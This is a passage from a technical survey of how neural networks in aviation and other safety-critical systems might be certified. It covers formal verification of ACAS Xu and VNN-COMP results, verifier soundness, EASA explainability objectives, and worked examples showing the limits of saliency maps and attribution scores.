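The founding case, from 2017, concerns ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The system originally chose its advice from a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which worried engineers because certified avionics have little memory. Researchers trained 45 networks to replace the table, using less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn, and the system gives the one with the lowest score.

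Earlier certification work on the system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that no number of simulations could rule out faults between the tested points, and tried to prove ten properties instead. These are five of them:

| Property | Inputs covered | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| "Clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | Slow intruder at least 55,948 feet away, own aircraft fast | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 |
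| "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score | The same | Proved for 1 network, counterexamples for 35 |
| The advice is never "clear of conflict" | Intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead and approaching nearly head-on, both aircraft fast | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
| The advice is never a strong turn | Every distance, angle and speed, with large vertical separation | No answer for the 1 network tested |
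| The advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Intruder behind and to one side, large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left" | Counterexample for the 1 network tested |

Their verifier, Reluplex, extends a standard method for solving linear inequalities. It assigns a trial value to every quantity in the network, repairs the values that break a rule, and splits a neuron into its on and off cases only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues found that after Reluplex had split about 10% of the neurons, the bounds often determined whether each of the others was on or off. This made the problem manageable, although 300 neurons have about 10⁹⁰ on/off patterns. They also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so any method is likely to be impractical for some networks. Proving the first property still took an average of 2.7 hours per network.

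The second property was itself faulty, even though the verifier worked. Katz and colleagues report that the behaviour in the 35 counterexamples turned out to be acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. Formal verification depends on good requirements as much as testing does, although here it exposed the bad one.

A proof also applies only to inputs in *X*. The third property covers intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, so its proof gives no assurance about one at 1,400 feet.

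### What current verifiers can prove

Since 2020, researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. α,β-CROWN combines linear bound propagation on a graphics processor with branch-and-bound. It also won in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

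The table gives its results on seven sets of problems. The parameters are the network's weights and biases.

| Network's task | Parameters | Inputs | Solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026 | Proofs and counterexamples in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advice | 13,000 | 5 | 100% | 100% | 139 and 47 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 100% | 100% | 45 and 17 |
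| Images, small transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 62.5% | 61.5% | 123 and 0 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 95.6% | 80.0% | 0 and 36 |
| Images, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 64.5% | 80.0% | 127 and 33 |
| Images, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 87.5% | 88.5% | 139 and 38 |
| Images, VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 100% | 100% | 18 and 0 |

Verifiers have improved greatly on ACAS Xu. The competition now checks the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 problems. In 2026, three verifiers solved all of them, including the problems Reluplex had failed to solve. The limit was 116 seconds per problem, and α,β-CROWN needed about two seconds for many of them.

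Collins Aerospace submitted the aircraft-part problems to give researchers a realistic avionics case. They include checks for monotonicity (the output must move in the right direction when certain inputs change) and checks that predicted life stays within a set range when sensor readings fall within given ranges. Seven verifiers solved all 62 problems. Formal verification is now a practical source of evidence for networks of this size with meaningful inputs.

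The percentages for images need more careful reading because "solved" includes counterexamples. On the traffic-sign networks, no verifier proved any property, although two of the three networks recognise more than 95% of German test signs correctly. The people who propose the problems also choose their difficulty. For the 100-class images, they removed every case that a basic method could prove, so the solve rate does not apply to a typical set of images.

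The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many as the transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved all of its problems, which range from changes to a single pixel to changes to every pixel. If *X* is small enough, most neurons stay on or off throughout it, and the network is almost linear there. Transformers also contain operations harder to bound than a ReLU. Bensalem and colleagues wrote in 2023 that verifiers could handle either large networks or many disturbed inputs, but not both. The VGG16 results have made that claim partly out of date.

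Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One network classified 83.5% of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved 66.0% both correct and robust when each pixel could change by up to 2 of its 255 brightness steps. For changes of up to 8 steps, the figures for another network of the same design were 57.2% and 35.5%. Neither network would be acceptable for most high-assurance functions.

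### Describing the inputs

A verifier needs the set of inputs *X* to be defined mathematically. For ACAS Xu, "an aircraft closer than 500 metres" can be written as a range for one input, but "an image containing a pedestrian" has no equivalent mathematical definition. The lack of a specification therefore limits proof as well as testing.

Some control networks avoid the problem because their inputs are few and physical. The competition includes cersyve, a set of control tasks with two to six inputs such as position and speed. Each network combines the controller, a model of the machine and a safety certificate, which is a function meant to identify states from which the machine will stay safe. The verifier must show that the certificate is valid everywhere in a bounded region of states. In 2026 three verifiers solved all 12 problems, with six proofs and six counterexamples.

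To verify a network that takes camera images, researchers have tried putting a generator in front of it, a second network that produces an image from a few numbers. In one set of 60 problems, the combined network steers a taxiing aircraft and has four inputs: the distance from the centre line, the heading error and two numbers that vary the scene. *X* is then a range for each input, and the verifier can treat the combined network as an ordinary problem with few inputs. Nine verifiers solved all 60 problems.

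This is a clever way to give pixels a physical meaning, but the proof covers only the images the generator can produce. If its training photographs included no fresh lines of tar, the proof probably doesn't cover images that show them. The certifier would need separate evidence that the generator covers what the real camera will record. Li and colleagues found that researchers often don't fully specify such assumptions about sensing and perception.

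Another approach is to describe a physical disturbance by the range of values it can give each pixel. In the MetaRoom problems, a camera moves slightly indoors, and researchers calculate the lowest and highest value each pixel can take during the movement. In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 properties and found counterexamples to six. But the movements are tiny, such as 0.01 mm forwards or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. The ranges also allow combinations of pixel values that no camera position would produce, so a counterexample may be an image that could never occur.

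### Why local proofs do not cover the ODD

Proving local robustness around each of a million runway test images would not prove that the network works throughout its operational design domain. A proof covers a new photograph only if every pixel is within the permitted distance of the same pixel in that proof's test image. If the permitted distance is two brightness steps, even the next frame from the same camera may not be covered.

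When a network has few inputs, engineers can cover the whole input range by dividing it into boxes and proving a property for each one. Cutting each of the five ACAS Xu inputs into 20 slices gives 3.2 million boxes. But for a greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels, cutting each pixel's range just once gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ boxes, a number with more than 3,000 digits.

Local proofs can still support a statistical claim. Each test image becomes a stricter trial, which the network passes only if it gives the right answer for the image and for everything within the margin. If the network passed on all 10,000 independent images, the 3/*n* rule would give 95% confidence that it would fail the stricter trial on no more than 3 in 10,000 images from the same source. For the CIFAR-10 network that passed on 66.0% of 10,000 images, Hoeffding's inequality gives 99.9% confidence that the true share is within about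 two percentage points of that figure. The proofs make each trial more informative but do not reduce the number of trials needed to demonstrate a given failure rate.

With a local proof, testers no longer have to assume that inputs within the margin behave alike. The proof also shows that a malicious change to a few pixels cannot alter the answer, as long as the change stays within the margin.

But the margin is too small to cover most hazards at an airport. Fog or low sun changes nearly every pixel by far more than two brightness steps. A robust network can also be useless, since one that always answers "no runway" is robust on every image without a runway. If the output is the runway's position, it should change when the runway moves in the picture, so engineers have to prove that the error stays within a limit rather than that the answer stays constant.

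### Errors in the verifier

A verifier is a complicated program and can contain mistakes. In the main track of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong. The winner had one wrong answer, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. Agate, in which a late bug had corrupted the counterexamples, had the most, with 955. These counts combine false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples. False proofs are more dangerous because they might lead a certifier to accept a faulty network.

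False proofs are also harder to detect. The organisers usually do not know the right answer, so they learn that a proof is false only when another verifier finds a valid counterexample. In 2026 a verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while the winner proved only 123. ACT received full marks. Its proofs may be correct, but the people who proposed these problems had removed the images for which they could find a counterexample, and they warn that the set may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other problems.

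Two other sets of problems address this directly. One consists of logic puzzles with known answers, converted into networks. The other, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples that its designers have hidden from the usual search methods.

Rounding causes subtler errors. Most verification methods reason about exact real numbers, but both the verifier and the installed network round their results. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that Reluplex did not guarantee soundness because it used rounded arithmetic for speed. In 2025 Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another. A verifier called NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 problems with 100-class images, and it came first on that set when the organisers required counterexamples to violate the property exactly. When they allowed a tolerance of one millionth, 19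 of those proofs counted as wrong and NNV's score fell to zero.

The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to lie exactly within *X* and specify the software that runs the network. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the counterexample still earns points but cannot overturn another verifier's proof. This scoring suits a competition, but a certifier needs a result for the program that will fly. One solution is to leave a margin. The hand proof showed that *y* is at most 0.3 when the limit was 0.35, so the installed program would meet the limit if rounding never changed its output by more than 0.05. Engineers would have to prove this bound on rounding for all of *X*. Some verifiers can account for rounding in the proof itself. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, does so when it runs on an ordinary processor.

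Proof checking is the more general remedy for verifier errors. The verifier writes out its proof as a certificate, and a much simpler program checks each step. For the hand-worked network, a certificate that *y* never exceeds 0.2 would list the four on/off cases and show how the input limits imply the result in each. With both neurons on, for instance, *y* = 2*x*₁ − 1, and doubling the limit *x*₁ ≤ 0.6 gives *y* ≤ 0.2. The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every possibility and that the arithmetic is right. Because it does no searching, it can use exact arithmetic, even though that is slower. The certificates may be long, since Reluplex made about 1.5 million splits to prove the first ACAS Xu property for 41 networks, but a computer can check long certificates without serious difficulty.

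Once a verifier's certificate has been checked, it no longer matters how the verifier was built. This is becoming more important. Two researchers built Vibecheck, which came second in 2026, by directing an AI coding assistant for two months. It solved 3,108 problems in the main track without a wrong answer, but an assessor would struggle to judge it by the usual evidence of how its developers worked.

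The competition does not yet require certificates for proofs, though Ladner and colleagues call this a longer-term goal. In the meantime, a certifier could check a result with several verifiers, but the leading ones use similar methods and may share mistakes, as separately written programs do. A checked certificate would be stronger evidence, but people would still have to judge whether *X* and *P* express what the aircraft needs.

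## The argument for explanations as certification evidence

A verifier can prove only the properties that someone has thought to specify, and engineers are unlikely to specify one about the colour of the grass beside a runway. Explanation methods instead start from the trained network and are meant to show what it relies on. One common kind produces a saliency map, a copy of the image in which brighter pixels had more influence on the output. If the grass is bright in the map and the runway is dark, engineers learn that the network depends on the grass, which they had no reason to check.

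Some engineers and certifiers hope that explanations can provide some of the assurance for neural networks that reading code provides for ordinary software. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists explainability among the main elements of the proposed framework for AI in European aviation. The testing company DEKRA says safety engineers must add new techniques, including model interpretability, to their classical ones.

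### Five premises

The reasoning behind this hope runs as follows:

1. A certifier must be able to link what a component does to what its developers intended.
2. Nobody can make that link for a trained network by reading its implementation.
3. Explanation methods can restore the link.
4. The explanations are faithful, which means that they describe what the network really computes.
5. The explanations hold throughout the ODD, and not just for the few inputs that somebody examined.

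If all five are true, explanations can serve as certification evidence. Suppose a certifier wants evidence that the runway-finding network recognises runways by their edges and markings. The certifier cannot tell this from the weights, so engineers produce saliency maps for 200 approaches, and the maps highlight edges and markings. The maps are good evidence only if the highlighted pixels determined the output and the 200 approaches are a reliable guide to all the others the network will meet in service.

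Even then, certifiers would have to demand explanations only if no other evidence could link behaviour to intent, and for some networks other evidence can. Engineers can compare the Collins cruising-altitude network with the algorithm it replaces, and verifiers have proved properties of the ACAS Xu networks over whole ranges of distance and speed, both without explaining how the networks work.

The word "link" also covers two requirements. A certifier may want evidence that the component's outputs match what people intended, which tests and proofs can supply. Or the certifier may want to trace parts of the implementation to those intentions, as is done for ordinary code. DO-178C requires both. The case for explanations depends mostly on traceability, because a network that passes enough tests has already met the first requirement.

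A person can read an implementation without understanding it. Delseny and colleagues recall the expert systems of the 1990s, AI programs that reasoned from explicit rules of the form "if *a*, then *b*". A specialist could read and correct any single rule, but when there were many rules, users could not follow how the program had reached a decision. Listing the rules it had used was not enough, and later systems let users ask what, why and how. Explaining a decision therefore requires selecting and summarising the reasons for it, as well as stating them truthfully.

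### Tracing neurons to features

Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, made an early attempt to build explanation into certification. They identified three aims behind established practice and proposed a way to pursue each one for a neural network:

| Aim | Ordinary software | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| The specification is valid | Prototypes, design reviews and acceptance tests | The same, plus checks on the training data, which form part of the specification |
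| People can understand the implementation | Links between requirements and code | Links between individual neurons and features of the input |
| The implementation is correct | Tests, with coverage measures such as MC/DC | Formal proof of safety properties, in place of coverage measures |

A feature here is a condition that a person can name. For example, one neuron in a driving network might switch on only when another car is alongside on the left. With a list of which neurons respond to which features, a reviewer could check that the network responds to the conditions that matter and question any neuron that responds to something irrelevant. Reviewers of ordinary code use traceability in much the same way.

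Cheng and colleagues tried the approach on a network that suggests how a car should move on a motorway. Its 84 inputs describe the car's own speed, the nearest vehicle in each direction and the road. Its output is a probability distribution over possible sideways speeds and forward accelerations. The critical safety requirement was that the network never suggest moving left at high speed when a vehicle is on the left. They first checked that the training data contained no examples of this manoeuvre, then used formal verification to find the highest average leftward speed that each of six networks could suggest in that situation.

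For five of the networks, the maximum ranged from 0.47 to 2.11 metres per second, although all were trained on the same data. A car would take more than seven seconds to cross a 3.5-metre lane at the lower speed and less than two at the higher. The verifier timed out before finding the maximum for the largest network, but proved in about three hours that its output could never exceed 3 metres per second. Clean training data did not guarantee a safe network, and proofs were needed to show how much the networks differed.

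Cheng and colleagues found that techniques such as deconvolution, which works backwards from a neuron to the input patterns that activate it, could provide only a partial understanding of a neural network.

Even a complete list of neurons and features would leave out something important, because it would not tell a reviewer what the later layers do with each neuron's output. Suppose that two networks both have a neuron that outputs 1 when there is a car on the left and 0 otherwise. They calculate the leftward speed in metres per second as

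speed = 1 − 0.9 × neuron

speed = 1 + 0.9 × neuron

When a car is alongside, one network's suggested speed is 0.1 metres per second and the other's is 1.9. The neuron traces to the same feature in both networks, so the reviewer would also need links from features to outputs.

### What understanding would give a certifier

Delseny and colleagues, who include engineers from aircraft, car and railway companies, asked more generally what explanations are for. They say people understand a system when they can work out how it will behave without running experiments on it.

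People who test a neural network have no firm reason to extend a result from one image to a group of similar ones. A good explanation might provide that reason, which certifiers would value highly.

An explanation that supports such reasoning must be interpretable, so that people can relate it to what they already know. It must also be complete enough for their purpose, both in its precision and in its scope, the range of conditions for which it is valid. Predicting where a ball will land, for example, doesn't require general relativity. For neural networks, more complete explanations tend to be harder to interpret. A saliency map is easy to look at but covers only a single image, while the full list of weights describes the network exactly for every input but is too complex for a reader to understand.

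Delseny and colleagues see explanations in certification as a way to give the authority confidence in the design and to help an operator control the system. An authority can spend a long time on precise technical detail, but an operator may have only seconds.

What an operator needs also depends on the task. A doctor reviewing a network's diagnosis has to know why the network produced that diagnosis rather than another. A driver supervising an automated car has to see immediately the car's decision and the object that triggered it, perhaps through a display laid over the view of the road. A person taking back control from a system needs to know what is happening, why the system cannot continue and what actions are available. Delseny and colleagues argue that this person does not need to know the network's internal logic at that point, and that it may even be a harmful distraction.

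An explanation that is good for an operator may be poor evidence for a certification authority, because its designers deliberately left out most of the detail. Pilots may find a display helpful even if the network relies on the wrong parts of the image.

A fully autonomous system has no operator, but investigators will want explanations after a serious failure. They have to find the root cause and determine how widely the same failure could occur. An explanation of the recorded event may be enough to find the cause. But to judge whether a repair is adequate, investigators also need to know about other inputs, so the requirement to cover the ODD applies here too.

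Delseny and colleagues wrote in 2021 that an authority had no guarantee that anyone could produce a sufficiently precise explanation of a network, and that no concrete methods existed for showing that an explanation was correct. They listed how far, if at all, certification needs explainability as an open challenge.

They also report the objection that if developers could extract a nearly complete causal account of what a network does, they could use it instead of the network. The objection is strong for perception, because a full account of how to recognise a runway would be the specification that nobody has managed to write. It is weaker for tasks such as ACAS Xu, where engineers already had a full account and wanted networks only to save memory. An explanation can also be complete for one purpose, such as showing that the colour of the grass has no influence, without containing enough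 to replace the network.

### Explanations for developers and for users

EASA has drafted objectives based on the distinction between audiences. Its concept paper defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. Development and post-operational explainability covers the detailed view of the model that developers, certification authorities and accident investigators need. Operational explainability is for pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers, who need explanations of the outputs they have to act on.

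The second issue of the concept paper has 19 objectives under this heading, EXP-01 to EXP-09 for developers and investigators and the rest for users:

| Objectives | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| EXP-01 to EXP-03 | List the people other than users who need explanations, establish what they need, and document methods that provide it |
| EXP-04 to EXP-07 | Give the system a measure of confidence in its outputs, and monitor whether inputs, outputs and confidence stay within stated limits |
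| EXP-08 and EXP-09 | Record the monitoring results and other data for safety assessment and investigation |
| EXP-10 to EXP-12 | Establish which outputs need explaining to users, and provide clear explanations that help users judge whether an output is appropriate |
| EXP-13 to EXP-16 | Fit the detail and timing to the user and the situation, and provide more on request |
| EXP-17 | Ensure that explanations are valid |
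| EXP-18 and EXP-19 | Train users to respond to the monitors, and tell them about unsafe operating conditions |

EXP-02 comes closest to the five-premise argument. EASA expects explanations for developers and authorities to strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help detect remaining bias and support the claim that there is no unintended behaviour.

EASA cites two groups of explanation methods for image networks. Some describe the network as a whole, for example by finding the images that most strongly activate a particular neuron. Others, such as saliency maps and local approximations, describe a single output. A local approximation is a simpler model that imitates the network near one input. EASA calls these methods illustrative and expects research to produce better ones, so it has not endorsed any of them as sufficient.

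EASA also expects explanations to supplement other evidence rather than replace it. It treats learning assurance, the planned control of data, training and testing, as a prerequisite, and considers explainability impractical without the confidence in performance that learning assurance provides. But it accepts that learning assurance may not make the inner design of a neural network transparent enough.

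Much of what EASA calls explainability, including the confidence measures, monitoring and recording covered by EXP-04 to EXP-09, does not depend on explanation methods. A monitor can flag an unfamiliar image even if nobody knows why the network gave its answer. Meeting these objectives gives an applicant useful safety evidence, but it does not show that explanations can restore the link between behaviour and intent.

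EXP-17, which covers validity, is the most direct requirement for faithful explanations. EASA suggests ways to comply with each of the six objectives before it, which cover clarity, relevance, detail and timing, but suggests none for EXP-17. This is a serious omission, because a clear, brief and timely explanation can still be wrong, and a user may be more likely to act on it than on a confusing one.

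EASA does not measure an explanation by how much trust it creates. An explanation that warns of a malfunction, for example, should not increase the user's trust. A crew should know in advance that the system will lower the landing gear, because lowering it affects how the aircraft flies, but in an emergency an explanation may be more useful afterwards. Pilots can also use what they learned about the system in training to work out why it acted as it did.

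How much explanation users need depends on how much authority the system has. If it only improves the information on an existing display, EASA considers current cockpit design rules sufficient. If it recommends a diversion airport, the pilots need reasons so that they can judge the recommendation. A fully autonomous aircraft, which is within the scope of the third issue that EASA proposed in June 2026, has no user who needs an explanation. But developers and authorities need explainability at every level of autonomy, to a degree that depends mainly on how critical the system is. This makes sense because safety depends more on the evidence gathered before approval when no one is present to question a bad output.

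### The SAFEXPLAIN project

SAFEXPLAIN, a European research project that began in October 2022, tried to build explainability into working safety-related systems. It had six partners, led by the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. insideHPC's *BSC’s SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025) describes the project's three cases. In the space case, a network identifies a satellite and estimates its position and orientation so that another spacecraft can dock with it. The other two are assisted braking in cars and detecting anomalies in railway signalling or onboard equipment.

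The partners demonstrated their common platform on the docking case, where the network influences decisions but does not make them alone. The platform also monitors for faulty sensors and drift. This design reduces what an explanation has to prove, because a wrong output need not lead directly to a wrong action.

The EU's research information service describes the first 18 months in CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*. The partners developed ways to ask three things about a prediction:

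- whether the input differs from the training data, as when a dog appears in front of a system trained only to identify people
- whether the model can make a trustworthy prediction even when the input is familiar
- whether the input contains enough information, which it may not if objects overlap

The answers help determine when a system should not rely on its network. They do not show which features the network uses, so they are closer to EASA's monitoring objectives than to the neuron-to-feature links that Cheng and colleagues wanted.

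The partners also distinguished three roles for a network. It can provide extra safety-related information, intervene in how the system manages safety, or carry out the safety function itself. Based on these roles, they designed safety architectures for different levels of integrity.

CORDIS reports that "relevant entities in the domain" had judged the project's safety lifecycle positively, but it does not name them or give their criteria. A lifecycle is a plan for developing and checking a system, so a positive judgment of it does not extend to a network built with it. The publications in CORDIS's *SAFE AND EXPLAINABLE CRITICAL EMBEDDED SYSTEMS BASED ON AI* include a 2024 paper on managing functional safety for AI and work on redundancy, timing and uncertainty. The project is reasonable evidence that engineers can fit such tools into a safety process, but it does not establish that any authority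 would accept an explanation where it now requires traceability.

insideHPC presents the project's approach as a complement to SOTIF, the safety of the intended functionality, which is the subject of the car standard ISO 21448. SOTIF concerns harm from a system in which nothing has broken. For example, a pedestrian detector may run exactly as its developers designed it and still miss someone in an unusual coat. Engineers who investigate that failure will find no faulty part or coding error, so they have good reason to ask what the network learned to look for.

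### Whether a certifier needs to understand the network

One premise of the argument so far is that certifiers must be able to connect a component's inner workings to what people intended. Society often manages without such a connection. Examiners license pilots on the basis of training, medical checks and test flights, without tracing their brain activity to requirements. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, although researchers still do not fully agree on how they cause unconsciousness. Regulators approve drugs largely because trials show that they work and are safe enough.

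Some engineering guidance also leaves room for opaque components. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues, 2022) includes a step in which developers determine whether a model needs to be explainable or interpretable, which implies that some models do not. TÜV AUSTRIA (2025) bases its audit catalogue for safety-critical AI on secure software development, functional trustworthiness, and ethics and data protection, without making explanation a separate pillar.

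EASA (2026), in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, likewise wants the level of explanation to fit the safety and operational context. It also says that a software tool may not need qualification if its users fully and independently verify its output. Nobody has to understand how such a tool works internally, because its users check each result against what they intended. Engineers can do this with a tool they use at their desks, but it is much harder with a network that reports a runway's position several times a second, because the check would need another source for the correct position.

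A scoring scheme cannot settle whether understanding is necessary. Experts could rate a network on explainability, determinism, complexity and other qualities, then calculate which safety integrity level it deserves. But if they give explainability a large weight, an explainable network will score well for that reason alone. The score would reflect the experts' opinions of what matters, and the certifier would still have to find out whether explainable networks fail less often.

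The comparison with drugs is a good argument for accepting an opaque network in a modest role, but a poor one where the target is 10⁻⁹. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial has a particular reaction, the 3/*n* rule gives 95% confidence that it affects no more than about one patient in 1,000. Regulators can accept this for a useful drug and watch for rarer reactions after approval. Similarly, 3,000 flight hours without a failure could support a network whose failure would be a minor condition, but they fall far short of the evidence needed for 10⁻⁹.

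An examiner can draw broad conclusions about a pilot from a few dozen landings because the examiner already knows a great deal about people in general. For example, a person who can find a runway in drizzle will still find it when the grass beside it has been watered. A certifier has no comparable knowledge of how a new network will behave outside its tests, and must get it from another source.

The best argument against relying on performance alone is that explanations can expose faults that tests miss when the test data is similar to the training data. Delseny and colleagues mention a well-known case in which a network had learned to tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background.

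Testing can miss this. Suppose that 95% of the wolf pictures and 5% of the husky pictures have snow in them. A network that relies only on snow to tell them apart would be right 95% of the time on new pictures from the same source. Testing it on more of those pictures would measure that accuracy more precisely but wouldn't reveal the reliance on snow. If half the pictures of each animal had snow in them, the network's accuracy would fall to 50%.

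Engineers who looked at saliency maps for a few pictures might notice the problem in an afternoon. They could also have found it by testing with pictures of huskies on snow, but only if someone had thought to vary the snow. Similarly, if saliency maps for the runway network highlighted grass, the developers would know which attribute missing from the ODD table to check first.

An explanation used to look for faults only has to suggest one that engineers can test for with new photographs, such as huskies on snow or runways beside green grass. It does not have to be faithful or cover the whole operational design domain (ODD). Testing for a fault that isn't there wastes some time, but if the tests do find the fault, their results are the evidence of it, and the certifier does not have to trust the explanation.

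An applicant who uses explanations as evidence that a network has no such fault must prove much more. If a set of saliency maps shows nothing odd, the network might be relying on the runway. But the maps might misrepresent what the network computes, or the fault might occur only in images that the applicant did not explain.

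## What explanation methods can and cannot establish

Explanation methods can give different but correct accounts of the same decision. For example, suppose an alarm has three sensors, *a*, *b* and *c*, which each output 0 or 1, and it sounds when 2*a* + *b* + *c* is at least 2. All three sensors output 1, so the alarm sounds, and a certifier wants to know why.

### Scores for each input

Feature attribution methods score each input's contribution to the output. For an image, the scores form a saliency map. In a safety case, the scores would support a claim such as "this output depended mainly on the runway's edges".

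SHAP, a popular attribution method, uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Start from a baseline with all three sensors at 0, switch them to 1 one at a time, and note which switch sets off the alarm. There are six possible orders:

| Order of switching | Sensor that sets off the alarm |
|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c* | *a* |
| *a*, *c*, *b* | *a* |
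| *b*, *a*, *c* | *a* |
| *c*, *a*, *b* | *a* |
| *b*, *c*, *a* | *c* |
| *c*, *b*, *a* | *b* |

Sensor *a* sets off the alarm in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 2/3, and the other two sensors get 1/6 each. An image has too many orders to try them all, so SHAP estimates the values from a sample.

Integrated gradients is another attribution method, which needs an output that changes smoothly enough to have a slope. A network with two ReLU neurons can do the alarm's job:

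output = ReLU(2*a* + *b* + *c* − 1) − ReLU(2*a* + *b* + *c* − 2)

The output is 1 when the alarm should sound and 0 when it should not. Kwiatkowska and Zhang give the general formula, which amounts to

score of an input = (its value − its baseline value) × (average slope of the output along the straight line from the baseline to the actual inputs)

As all three sensor readings rise together from 0 to 1, the total 2*a* + *b* + *c* rises from 0 to 4. The output changes only while the total is between 1 and 2, a quarter of the path. Over that quarter, the output's slope is 2 with respect to *a* and 1 with respect to each of *b* and *c*. Multiplying by 1/4 gives scores of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

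A plain gradient uses only the slope at the actual inputs. With the total at 4, small changes don't affect the output, so every score is 0. LIME produces yet another result. It fits a simple formula to the network's outputs for many altered copies of the input. If all eight combinations of sensor values count equally, the best linear fit is 0.75*a* + 0.25*b* + 0.25*c*.

| Method | *a* | *b* | *c* |
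|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Shapley values | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Linear fit, as in LIME | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Each row is correct by its method's own definition, but none shows what happens if sensor *a* breaks and outputs 0. The total would fall to 2, so the alarm would keep sounding.

A stricter alarm might need a total of at least 3 to sound. If sensor *a* breaks, this one stays silent. All four methods give the two alarms identical scores, so nobody could tell the alarms apart from the scores.

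### Inputs that guarantee the answer

A formal explanation is a minimal sufficient set of inputs. Their values guarantee the output whatever values the other inputs take, and removing any input from the set would break that guarantee. The original alarm has two such sets, {*a*} and {*b*, *c*}. The second does not contain *a*, so the alarm can still sound if *a* is lost. The stricter alarm's sets are {*a*, *b*} and {*a*, *c*}. Both contain *a*, which makes it a single point of failure, a weakness that safety assessments look for.

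Attribution scores can also be large for an input that appears in no minimal sufficient set. Suppose a train's warning light comes on when the train is in service and at least one of its three doors is open. If the train is in service with all its doors closed, the closed doors alone guarantee that the light is off, so the in-service signal is irrelevant. Some versions of SHAP average over the possible values of missing inputs instead of using a fixed baseline. With these versions, if every input is equally likely to be on or off, the in-service signal scores 17/64 and each door scores −15/64, so the irrelevant input has the largest score in absolute value.

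*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) presents a similar case, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that Shapley values can rank irrelevant inputs above relevant ones for yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs. The in-service signal's score is meaningful, because a train in service is more likely to show a warning. But an engineer who reads the largest score as the main reason for the output will investigate the wrong input.

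### Maps that survive new weights

The scores in these small examples are correct, but people could misread them. On real networks, the scores may not describe the network at all. If a saliency map depends on what the network has learned, then destroying what it has learned should change the map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests this in two ways. One test replaces the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. The other trains a network on shuffled labels, so there is nothing meaningful to learn.

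The review *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods fully passed. Many methods produced sensible-looking maps of a handwritten 0 for a network that had been trained on random labels and could only guess at new digits. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without any training. A certifier who saw a runway outlined in a map might be seeing the edges in the photograph and learning nothing about the network.

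Guided backpropagation, which traces only positive signals back through the network, was a prominent failure. An early version of the paper said random weights left the method's maps completely unaffected, but the accompanying code page, *sanity checks saliency*, corrects this claim. Deconvolution, one of the techniques Cheng and colleagues had considered for tracing neurons to features, also failed.

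Later work has made these results less clear-cut. *Playing the network backward* (2026) avoids a common similarity measure because earlier research found that its scores can stay misleadingly high. Some structure from the input image survives even in a random network, so two maps may look alike for reasons unrelated to the explanation method.

*qZACH-ViT* (2026) shows how much the choice of measure matters when testing whether an explanation depends on a network's learned weights. After all the weights were randomized, integrated-gradients maps had a cosine similarity of 0.628 with the originals, where 1 means identical proportions. A map built into the network scored 0.963, which on its own would suggest that the map barely depends on the learned weights. However, its ranking of image patches was negatively correlated with the original ranking, and the overlap between the top tenth of patches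 was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

Cosine similarity is misleading here because all the values are positive and similar in size. Two four-pixel maps with brightnesses of 5, 6, 5, 6 and 6, 5, 6, 5 have a cosine similarity of 0.98, although the brighter pixels in one are the dimmer pixels in the other.

Passing the tests is also weak evidence. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the tests necessary but not sufficient. A map can change when the weights change and still explain both networks incorrectly.

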